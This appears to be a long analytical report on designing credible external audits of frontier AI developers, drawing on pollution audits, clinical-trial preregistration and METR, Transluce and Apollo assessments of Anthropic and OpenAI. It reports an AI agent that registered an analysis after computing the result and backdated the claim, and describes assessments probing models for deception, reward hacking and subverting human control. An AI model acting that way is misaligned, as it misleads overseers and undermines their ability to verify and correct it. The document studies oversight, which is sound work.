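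Still, Local Law 144 did become too narrow, and its definition of a covered tool seems to have done more damage than its choice of metric. Critics can at least challenge a published impact ratio. The definition let employers decide alone and in private whether to have an audit at all, which is the most important decision about scope. An AI law could repeat this mistake if it covered only "deployed" models and let developers decide whether a model their own engineers use every day counts as deployed.

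Statutes also become outdated. New York City enacted Local Law 144 in December 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023, about 19 months later. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major AI model comes out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, a list of tests written into a similar law would predate five major models by the time enforcement began. It would be better for a law to specify things that change slowly, such as which companies and models it covers, the auditor's right to ask for records, and the duty to publish refusals. Auditors could then register their own tests each year.

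### The Gujarat pollution audits

Even a precise legal scope doesn't make auditors honest, as a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed. Since 1996 Gujarat had required certain industrial plants to hire private auditors, who measured specified pollutants and reported to the state regulator. The plants couldn't negotiate which pollutants the auditors measured, but they chose and paid the auditors.

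Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants under the new rules. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund, rather than the plant, paid the auditor a flat fee. Technicians repeated some of the measurements at a random sample of plants soon after the audit, and the auditors knew that this could happen. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

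The researchers measured pollution independently at plants under the old rules too. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied, and this more honest reporting led the plants to reduce their pollution.

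This is the best evidence for taking the choice and payment of auditors away from the companies they audit. It can't separate the effects of the new system's parts, because every plant in the system got random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. The results would have looked the same if auditors' fear of being caught by a repeat measurement had produced the whole improvement and central payment had contributed nothing. The accuracy bonus was added a year later, but comparing the two years doesn't isolate its effect either, because by then the auditors had a year's experience of the checks.

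Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one. That makes it unlikely that the scheme simply attracted more honest people, but the effects of the combined changes still can't be separated. Separating them would have required a group of plants for each of the eight combinations of the three features. Each group would have had about 59 plants, with far fewer available for any comparison of rare violations.

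AI regulators would want to know which feature mattered, because some are much harder to implement than others. A levy on developers could fairly easily finance a central fund to pay for audits. Random assignment needs a good supply of competent auditors, and few organisations can audit a frontier developer. If Bak-Coleman is right about their shared funders and staff, choosing one at random wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. Repeat checks need a second team with the same access as the first, so developers would probably resist them the most.

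Repeat checks would also be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, where a technician can return to the same chimney and measure the same kind of dust. A second team that measures how often a model lies will get a different answer if it uses other prompts, another grader or an updated model, even if the first team was honest. The check works only if the developer keeps the exact version tested and the first team has recorded its settings and pass marks. Even then, it can expose false results but not problems that nobody was required to measure.

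## Whether plans fixed in advance reduce selective reporting

Repeat checks like Gujarat's can catch a false reading, but they can't show that somebody took twenty readings and published only the best five. For more than two decades, medical researchers have registered their plans in advance to guard against this, and psychologists and economists have followed. Registered plans have made selective reporting much easier to detect but haven't reliably prevented it, and vague plans seem to do very little.

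### What the journals left out

A drug company that wants to sell a medicine in the United States must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its trial plans before the trials start and the results afterwards, good or bad. The FDA's files therefore include trials that journals never published. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues used these files to check the published evidence on 12 antidepressants, which companies had tested in 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

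According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of such cases, the FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the 36 trials with negative or doubtful results, 22 were never published, and 11 of the 14 that were published gave the impression that the drug had worked. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%.

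Some companies disguised bad results when they published them. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* followed 105 antidepressant trials, including the original 74, and found ten that the FDA considered negative or questionable but that looked positive in print. The articles left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome with a secondary one, which nobody could have known without the FDA's files. Some companies also disguised bad results by pooling trials. According to *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, 23 of the 74 trials appeared only in articles that combined several trials, and those articles seldom gave each trial's own result on its original question.

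An AI developer could hide a bad audit result, without leaving out any data, by reporting only an average. In the invented audit of 60 cells, suppose one model misbehaves in 8% of runs in one cell and in 1% of runs in its other 14. Its average is about 1.5%, below the 2% that the auditor treats as acceptable.

Reporting improved after medical journals began requiring trial registration in 2005 and US law did the same in 2007. In a follow-up study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Companies had reported 7 of the 15 negative trials transparently (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs. Journal articles overstated the newer drugs' average effect by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10 for the older ones.

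Turner and colleagues' list of trials suggests that registration contributed to the improvement in reporting. Eight of the 15 negative trials have a public registry number, and companies reported six of those eight transparently. Of the seven trials without a number, companies reported one transparently and never published the other six. But five of those six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so decisions about a single product could explain most of the gap. Turner and colleagues also point out that lawsuits and bad publicity might have improved reporting without any new rules.

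### Two comparisons that favour registration

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main thing the trial was designed to measure. Only two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards did. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, and all the later ones had.

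The most persuasive detail is that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, they could have claimed success in almost half of these trials.

This still doesn't prove that registration caused the drop, because registration coincides exactly with the later period, and anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. Kaplan and Irvin found that the share of trials using a placebo had barely changed, so tougher comparisons were probably not the reason. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder to show that a new treatment helps, and the institute had taken a more direct part in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their design doesn't allow causal conclusions.

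The dates raise a further doubt. Funding for 18 of the 25 registered trials began before 2000, the year the US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened. Many of those researchers had probably started work before they could register there, although they could still have registered before seeing their results. Only one of the 18 trials found a benefit, as did one of the seven whose funding began later. The numbers are tiny, but they provide no evidence that registering at the very start made the difference.

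Psychology has a stricter procedure, the registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone has results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

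A success rate of 96% is hard to believe. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, notes that a large project that repeated published psychology experiments got significant results in only 36% of the repeats, although 97% of the originals had been significant. So registered reports probably remove a good deal of selection. But researchers choose the format themselves, and they may prefer it for ideas they already doubt. Scheel and colleagues say only that reduced bias is a plausible factor. O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, set out to compare registered reports with closely matched ordinary papers because there was relatively little evidence on whether the format worked as intended.

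The comparison also can't separate the effect of the plan from the effect of the journal's promise to publish. A researcher who knows that the paper will be published whatever the results are has much less reason to look for a striking one. In an audit, the nearest equivalent to that promise is a guaranteed right to publish, which could matter as much as the registered scope.

### Plans that nobody compared with the results

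In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015 against the plan its researchers had filed before starting. Of the 67 trials, 58 had undisclosed discrepancies. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 outcomes without disclosing that these weren't in the plans. The team counted any declared change as correct, so the researchers could have avoided these discrepancies by explaining what they had changed.

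The COMPare team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that any interested reader could compare an article with its plan, which took the team between one and seven hours per trial. Both journals also said that they lacked space for every planned outcome, although articles in the study included an average of five undeclared extra outcomes.

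Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* argued that planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong, and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". That's true, but the reporting guidelines already allow researchers to change an outcome if the article reports the change and gives the reason.

COMPare didn't judge whether each discrepancy changed a trial's conclusion, so 58 isn't a count of misleading trials. An earlier review, which Goldacre and colleagues cite, found that switching favoured significant results in about half the trials checked for this. COMPare also found a trial with three different sets of planned outcomes, in two registries and a protocol. An audit could easily have three different scopes too, in the contract, the registry and the developer's announcement. The parties should say at the start which version counts.

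Selective reporting also occurs in social science. One paper compared published articles with the original designs of survey experiments run through a shared American programme. About 40% of the studies left out some of their experimental conditions, and about 70% left out some of the outcomes in the questionnaire.

Legal duties haven't solved the problem either, because the authorities have barely enforced them. US law has required many drug trials to register and post their results since 2007. Turner and colleagues reported in 2022 that offenders had incurred more than $5 billion in fines that the government had not collected.

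### Detailed plans and bare registrations

The most useful evidence for designing an audit registry comes from economics. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022) collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles reporting randomised trials in 15 leading journals. They were looking for p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it passes the usual 5% threshold for significance. When many studies are compared, p-hacking shows up as too many results just past the threshold and too few just short of it.

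Registration alone made no clear difference to the bump in results just past the significance threshold. Some researchers had also filed a full analysis plan, which specifies the hypotheses they will test and how they will test them. Among registered trials, the share of near-threshold results that were significant was about ten percentage points lower where there was such a plan. Studies with a plan also showed less publication bias. A significant result was an estimated 1.38 times as likely to be published as an insignificant one, compared with 2.09 times for registered studies without a plan. The paper's conclusions are the same in the journal version, published in 2024.

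Economists choose whether to write a plan, and the careful ones may p-hack less anyway, so the link between plans and less p-hacking doesn't prove that plans cause the reduction. A causal effect is still plausible, because a registration that records only that a study will take place leaves the researcher free to change nearly everything else.

Late registration is another weakness. Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as pre-registered if it was registered at any time before it ended. When they required registration before the trial started, only 29 articles qualified. The American Economic Association's journals have required a registration number for field experiments since January 2018, yet only 35% of the test results in those journals came from trials registered before they ended. If an audit registry required a number but nobody checked the registration date, the rule could be evaded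 in the same way.

### Pre-registered studies of AI models

AI researchers can try far more versions of an experiment than psychologists can, because another run takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro showed the danger by trying 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether a number mentioned earlier shifts a model's later estimate towards it. Depending on the model, the prompt and the treatment of extreme answers, the estimates shifted anywhere from strongly towards the number to strongly away from it. A researcher could have reported any of these results and still described the method accurately. Vaccaro therefore wants researchers to state in their registrations how many prompts and models they tried beforehand.

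Several studies from 2026 registered a plan and reported how closely they followed it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which examines what language models say about themselves, fixed 13 expected outcomes, most with numerical limits, before scoring any predictions on the final test data. It reports that nine came out as expected, one partly did and three failed. Its researchers had also written replacement wording in advance for each claim that might fail. Auditors and developers should do the same. If HireVue and its auditor had agreed beforehand on the sentence that each possible result would justify, the company would have found it harder to stretch the conclusion to all its products.

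*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) stored its prompts, pass marks and scoring programs in a version-controlled file before collecting data. If the researchers find a flaw in a criterion after running experiments, they keep the old file as the record for those experiments. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) waived a stopping rule in its plan. After a check on one model halted a run, the researchers let the run continue while the check recorded failures. They logged each deviation and which outputs they had seen at the time.

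Other studies strayed further from their plans. *Frontier Lag* registered a plan to examine only the abstracts of papers, then added the full text of 4,766 of them. This did little harm, because the abstracts remained the main analysis. However, the study also left out several registered analyses. The researchers say that its smaller deviations don't affect the results, but readers can check this only by requesting the log.

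*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether AI models withhold medical information from patients that they would give to doctors. The registered plan excluded pilot data from the main analyses, but 540 of the 785 scores behind the main results came from a pilot. The plan also called for checking the AI judge that produced those scores against human doctors, and revising its instructions if agreement was too low, but Gringras skipped this check. On the seven responses that both had scored, the AI judge gave an average harm score of 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 4, while the two doctors gave averages of 0.14 and 0.00. When a second AI judge that agreed much better with the doctors scored the responses, models still withheld more from patients, but the difference was 0.22 points instead of 0.38.

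Gringras disclosed all this in a table that lists each registered test beside the one that was run. Most of the medical articles in COMPare disclosed less, and the table lets a reader discount the larger figure. The case also shows how researchers can truthfully call a study pre-registered after dropping its most important safeguard.

The worst lapse was in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), where an AI agent designed, ran and wrote up the studies under a human author's direction. One analysis was registered a day after the agent had computed its result, in a document that claimed the registration came first. The paper discloses this and says the document has been withdrawn. Agents can now run an experiment and draft its supposed advance plan within the same hour, so a date supplied by whoever ran the tests is very weak evidence that the plan came first.

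Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose, in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, that researchers register their whole procedure and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They can't secretly test it on that model beforehand, because the model doesn't exist yet. Thomas and colleagues registered their own experiment on 25 March 2026, and the next suitable model, xAI's Grok 4.20, appeared six days later. Seven set-ups had produced a false result on the previous model, GPT 5.4, and only one of them did so on Grok 4.20.

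GPT 5.4 wasn't on the registered list of earlier models, because it had only just come out. The researchers disclosed that they had added it, and the addition doesn't seem to have helped them. If GPT 5.3 Chat, the last model on the list, replaces GPT 5.4, there are five misleading set-ups, and none of them works on Grok 4.20.

A bigger problem is the low bar for a false result. In one of the two tasks, the correct answer was about 50 out of 100, and a set-up counted as misleading if it reached 53. A hundred coin tosses would give fewer than 53 heads about 69% of the time, so it isn't surprising that 73% of the misleading set-ups in that task failed on the next model. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether tricks that fool one model also fool the next. The idea about timing doesn't depend on that result, and auditors could apply it by registering a scope before the developer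 has finished the model. Their rule for choosing the model would need to be precise enough for an outsider to apply.

All these accounts of deviations come from the researchers themselves. Nobody seems to have systematically checked published AI evaluations against their original plans, as COMPare did for medical trials, so the rate of undisclosed changes is unknown. These were also research studies rather than developer-commissioned audits, and no product launch depended on them.

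### What audits can borrow

The economics results suggest that a registry should refuse any entry that lacks exact versions, numbers of runs and pass marks, because a vague entry amounts to registration without a plan.

Someone also has to compare the report with the plan, and it shouldn't be the auditor, the developer or an unpaid volunteer. At COMPare's pace, checking a complicated audit might take a few days, a small expense compared with the $300,000 or more that even a basic audit of a frontier developer might cost. The parties could pay an outside checker in advance and agree to publish the comparison with the report, so that a correction wouldn't depend on an editor's willingness to publish it.

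Enforcement is harder to copy. The FDA had a nearly complete record of trials because companies could not sell a drug without submitting them. Journals could have refused articles that didn't match the trial's plan, but mostly chose not to. A voluntary AI registry would be weaker than either, since a developer could leave an awkward audit unregistered. A buyer or regulator that accepted only registered audits would give developers a reason to register them.

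Other parts of the medical experience don't apply well to AI audits. A large trial recruits patients at many hospitals and can usually continue if one drops out. An audit of an unreleased model depends on one developer for access, and if the developer refuses, the auditors can record the refusal but still won't have the result.

An AI model can also change more easily during a test than a drug can. As Vaccaro notes, a provider may change how a model behaves without changing its name. An auditor could register a small set of questions to repeat every week. A clear shift in the answers would suggest that the model had changed, and the auditor could then separate the results from before and after the shift.

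Finally, there are too few audits to detect selective reporting statistically. Brodeur and colleagues had 1,164 near-threshold results from registered trials when they found the ten-point difference. One audit of 60 cells might produce five such results, and another team may never test the same model in the same way. Even a large collection of audits would be hard to interpret, because incentives can favor either good or bad results. Drug companies nearly always want a positive result, whereas a developer wants clean cells and an auditor may want either a striking failure or another contract. Outsiders who suspect selective reporting in an audit will therefore usually have to compare its report with the plan line by line, which they can do only if they can see the whole plan.

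## Whether agreed terms hold when the developer controls access and publication

Outsiders have had little chance to check whether agreed terms held in audits of the leading AI companies, because the developer usually decides what the auditor sees and has some control over what the auditor publishes. From October 2025 to December 2026, developers seem to have mostly kept to the terms they agreed, and the newer agreements gave auditors more freedom. But even the newer terms let a developer withhold the evidence that readers would most want to check. The one open dispute, between OpenAI and Apollo Research, is over terms too vague to show who is right.

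### A review that needed OpenAI's approval

METR was one of the outsiders who reviewed OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous before the model's release. In its October 2025 account, METR called the scope "intentionally narrow". OpenAI's guidelines required each recommendation to be relevant to catastrophic risk, to concern either extra tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, and to be something OpenAI could carry out within 14 working days. The time limit would have ruled out a two-month laboratory study, however informative. METR also didn't consider whether OpenAI should release the model.

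The scope also shrank at some point, dropping the mitigations (ways to reduce the danger) that an earlier version of the guidelines had covered. METR suggested one mitigation, which OpenAI didn't adopt. METR recorded the change in scope in a footnote but didn't explain it.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for deciding that a model has reached "High" capability, a danger level in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI makes that decision through what it calls "a holistic process". An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, which involves spotting errors in laboratory procedures. Readers could not tell whether a model that also beat the experts on ProtocolQA would count as "High".

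When METR raised this again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It didn't share the thresholds, its reasoning for them or how it had registered them. Private pre-registration may discipline OpenAI's own staff, but it gives outsiders nothing to compare with the results. As a compromise, METR suggested that a developer could update its thresholds regularly, as long as it showed them to the public or outside reviewers before any test that used them. OpenAI could also have published a hash of the thresholds to date them without revealing them.

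METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI, which treats its drafts as confidential, asked for one material cut, the removal of a comparison between an early draft of its paper and the published version. METR had included the comparison to show how OpenAI had followed up the request for clear criteria. METR wrote that publication review hadn't changed its conclusions. The cut was still unfortunate, because outsiders catch undisclosed changes by comparing earlier and later texts, and this comparison concerned the only urgent request that OpenAI hadn't fully met.

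### Companies that could leave without notice

Four companies answered questions for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which appeared in May. METR assessed the companies, not particular products, over a fixed window from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR its most capable internal model at the time. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which of its non-public facts METR could use in the public report. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it, a clear improvement on the gpt-oss terms.

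However, a company could withdraw silently and for any reason until it approved the use of its non-public facts. It could therefore read its private report first and withdraw if it didn't like it.

A silent exit has the same effect as an unpublished drug trial. Suppose eight companies join an assessment, the auditor finds a serious failing at three of them, and two of those three leave. The published report covers six companies and describes one serious failing, so the rate looks like one in six instead of three in eight. If readers knew that eight companies had started, they could work out that the true rate was between one in eight and three in eight. Without that number, they would take the six companies for the whole group. Researchers later found the missing antidepressant trials in the FDA's files, but only the auditor and the company would know about a silent exit.

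Nothing suggests that any company left METR's pilot, but companies were allowed to leave silently, so the public would not have known if one had. The easy remedy is to announce on the first day which companies are taking part, or at least how many, though there are so few frontier developers that readers might guess from the number alone who had left. METR offered silent exit partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and some of them might have refused to join otherwise. That may have been a reasonable concession for a first attempt, but a company that has been through the process once has less need of the protection.

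METR was unusually frank about how those relationships affected its judgment. It set "a relatively high bar" for challenging redactions, and mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A good editor might cut such claims too, but METR mentioned cutting only unflattering ones, and applying that standard only to unflattering claims biases a report even if every remaining sentence is true. METR stands by its conclusions, and wanted later assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose.

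### Two reviews of Anthropic's own reports

METR had also been reviewing the Risk Reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence was too weak to establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR considered too small and badly framed. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

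The most useful part of this review is how METR published it. Anthropic planned to revise its report in response, so METR released two versions of the review, one on the report it first received and one on the expected revision, and advised people to read the original. If METR had published only the second, the miscounted answer could have disappeared from the record. Auditors should do the same whenever a developer gets to respond to a draft, so that the developer can correct mistakes and readers can still see what the auditor found before the correction.

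Anthropic's report relied heavily on evidence that the company hadn't made public. METR reviewed the report's argument but not whether it was appropriate to leave this evidence out, which was an important gap.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the next Risk Report on METR's behalf, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage, but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments, and these changes did not alter their conclusions.

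That speaks well of Anthropic, but published reviews are poor evidence of how often developers use a veto, because the reviews a developer blocks are not among them. Anthropic had announced METR's employee-like access five days earlier, but Jurkovic and colleagues had started under the old terms and expected different ones in future.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed two weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Together they did the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen of Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing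 power, headcount and AI use. Neither METR nor Anthropic seems to have published a scope before the work began. Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access only on 15 October, nine weeks after the start.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It left METR's main conclusions intact but removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers know this because METR, following a policy it had set out in mid-October, secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they were meant to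 protect.

Anthropic explained that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than commercial interest alone. If Anthropic has found ways to make AI research much faster, publishing them would speed up its rivals too, which people worried about the pace of AI should not want. But METR was studying how much faster the research was going, and nearly all good evidence of that reveals something about how Anthropic achieved it. Anyone could have predicted in August that this ground for redaction would cover much of the report. If Anthropic and METR had published that ground then, readers would have known early that they were likely to get conclusions without the best evidence, and METR could have looked for evidence it could publish.

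The redactions matter more here than they would in an audit with clear-cut evidence, where readers would lose little by taking the auditor's word. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to put it together. The conclusion therefore depends on judgment, and the redactions keep readers from using the same material to form their own.

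The part of the analysis that METR could publish shows how much the choice of method matters. METR's main estimate was that scores on an index of test results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reported that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods. An auditor who wanted a particular result could have reported only "barely faster" or "nearly three times as fast". Because METR published the range, readers can see that "about twice" is a central estimate. The estimate would have been stronger still if METR had registered its main method before seeing the data.

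METR's access revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that in August Anthropic publicly described its research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

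Anthropic's public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was more reassuring than the private text. No outsider could have noticed this without seeing both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish both the disagreement and the criticism of its wording, so the redactions can't have been made simply to hide embarrassing findings.

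### Parliament's request for the full text

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic to ask about the basis for the redactions in METR's report. A week later Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply the unredacted report or the missing information. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, said the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers.

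White also conceded the main objection in the letter: "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." White called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, so the company isn't using secrecy to dispute a finding that nobody else can check. But their agreement doesn't help a legislator who wants to know whether both are wrong.

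Anthropic has good reasons not to publish the evidence, but they are weaker reasons for withholding it from every public body. Commons committees can take evidence in confidence, and White didn't explain why letting a few members or a technical adviser read it privately would be too dangerous. OpenAI's pilot at least partly addresses this problem, because a committee of its foundation's board gets the unredacted findings.

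A better choice might be Britain's AISI, which already handles sensitive information about frontier models. Its staff could read the full report and tell the committee whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusion. White's letter praised Anthropic's work with the institute, but Anthropic also decides how far that cooperation goes. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, as the Financial Times had also reported. The decision raised fears in the UK that only Washington would get to review frontier AI.

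A developer limits an audit most completely by refusing to take part, because then there is no report, and so no redactions or disputed findings. The public learned of this refusal because journalists reported it. If AISI published a list of the models it had asked to test, with the developers' answers, the public wouldn't have to depend on the press to learn of refusals.

### Transluce's access log

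Transluce's pilot with OpenAI comes closest of these engagements to having a registered scope. Transluce published its terms on 13 November 2026, about three weeks before the work was due to begin. Its staff will spend six weeks examining whether OpenAI's internal tests give a good picture of deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model scores well without doing the task properly). They will see a handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected tests, documents from OpenAI's safety cases and many transcripts. They can also run some of their own tests. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

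As a registration, the announcement covers the audit's conditions better than its tests. It gives the duration, the subject and how disputes will be settled before anyone has results. It doesn't name the models, list the selected tests or define which results would count as bad, so a critic couldn't use it to check whether the final report leaves a test out. Transluce may have good reason for this, since it can hardly list OpenAI's internal tests before seeing them, but it could publish a fuller list after the first week.

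The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This withholds important information, but it has one advantage over redaction. OpenAI agreed to the rule before seeing any results, so it applies to good and bad results alike, whereas a developer that redacts a finished report knows exactly what it is removing. OpenAI could still keep a model internal because the results were bad, but delaying a product to hide a finding would be expensive, and many people would welcome the delay.

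Transluce's access log should be the best evidence against suspicions that OpenAI steered the audit, provided that the entries are specific. A useful entry might record that on 12 December Transluce asked for the results of all 40 internal deception tests, that OpenAI supplied 25 of its own choosing, and that Transluce therefore can't say whether the other 15 went worse. (These figures are invented.) An entry that said only "OpenAI declined some requests for test data" would be almost useless. A specific entry may contain non-public information, such as the existence of the 40 tests, and OpenAI may request its redaction. Transluce can in any case disclose whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected the audit's conclusions.

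A log also misses requests that the assessor never makes. An assessor can't request a record that it doesn't know exists, so OpenAI should give Transluce an index of its alignment tests at the start, including the ones it would rather not share. An assessor that wants to be invited back may also avoid requests that would annoy its host. METR admitted to restraint in similar circumstances, and there is no reason to think other assessors are immune. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, on terms that they haven't settled, so a log with no refusals could mean that OpenAI was willing to share or that Transluce avoided difficult requests.

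### Apollo's four questions

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) called for access equivalent to an employee's, because testing a nearly finished model can't catch problems that arise earlier, as they did before the attack on Hugging Face. Such tests can also be short. According to its list of past assessments, Apollo had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them.

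The pilot that OpenAI and Apollo announced on 16 November was far more ambitious. Six Apollo staff would work within OpenAI for four months to find out whether its models try to subvert human control, either over themselves or over their successors. Apollo Research set four questions:

- whether training rewards subversion
- whether tests can provoke it
- whether it occurs when OpenAI's staff use the models internally
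- whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it

OpenAI described the same four subjects as claims for Apollo to assess, such as "Training did not incentivize subversion." Apollo, as quoted by Mowshowitz, planned two public reports, which would include the questions it couldn't assess.

Less than three weeks later, Apollo's Alex Meinke complained that OpenAI was limiting the assessment to one part of one model's training. Apollo doesn't seem to have published a longer version of the complaint. If Meinke is right, most of the assessment is impossible. That access might show whether that part of training rewarded subversion, but it would reveal little about how models behave when OpenAI's staff use them.

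Mark Chen, replying for OpenAI, referred to Apollo's "initial access", so the disagreement may be about whether the narrow access is the whole assessment or only its beginning. OpenAI had announced two stages of work, which makes Chen's reading possible. But for the first stage alone, it had promised selected models and checkpoints (saved versions from during training), training data, monitoring records and researchers who could explain them. Access to one part of one model's training sounds like less than that. In a memo quoted by Faisal, the safety group Nightingale takes this view and calls the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

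Apollo has some incentive to exaggerate, because the talks are continuing and public pressure could win it more access. Chen suggested as much when he expressed disappointment at an "attempt to influence decision making". But Apollo has worked with OpenAI on several research projects and presumably hopes to do so again, and companies in that position seldom criticise a partner in public unless they think the problem is serious. Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), so the complaint is consistent with its earlier position.

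One term that has clearly held is Apollo's negotiated right to describe the limits on its work. Meinke could complain without asking OpenAI to approve the text, whereas METR needed OpenAI's approval for the text of its gpt-oss review. The right to protest doesn't restore the access, but it lets outsiders discount the final report if the access stays narrow.

Apollo's terms depended on the word "selected", and more precise wording would have prevented much of this argument. In its announcement, OpenAI describes the first part of METR's new alignment assessment as covering the company's "largest reinforcement learning run to date". (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its behaviour.) That phrase identifies a single training run, so both sides should know what it includes. Within that run, METR would set its own priorities and change its tests as it learned more, which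 is close to what Cotra wanted.

The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. It may be very useful, but OpenAI shouldn't count it as public oversight equal to that of the other three assessors.

### What employees may tell an assessor

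Auditors also depend on employees to tell them where to look, so a developer can weaken an audit by making its staff cautious, whether or not it means to.

Suppose a developer fires an engineer soon after the engineer talks to an auditor. The developer says the engineer broke its confidentiality rules, but the engineer says the conversation was the real reason.

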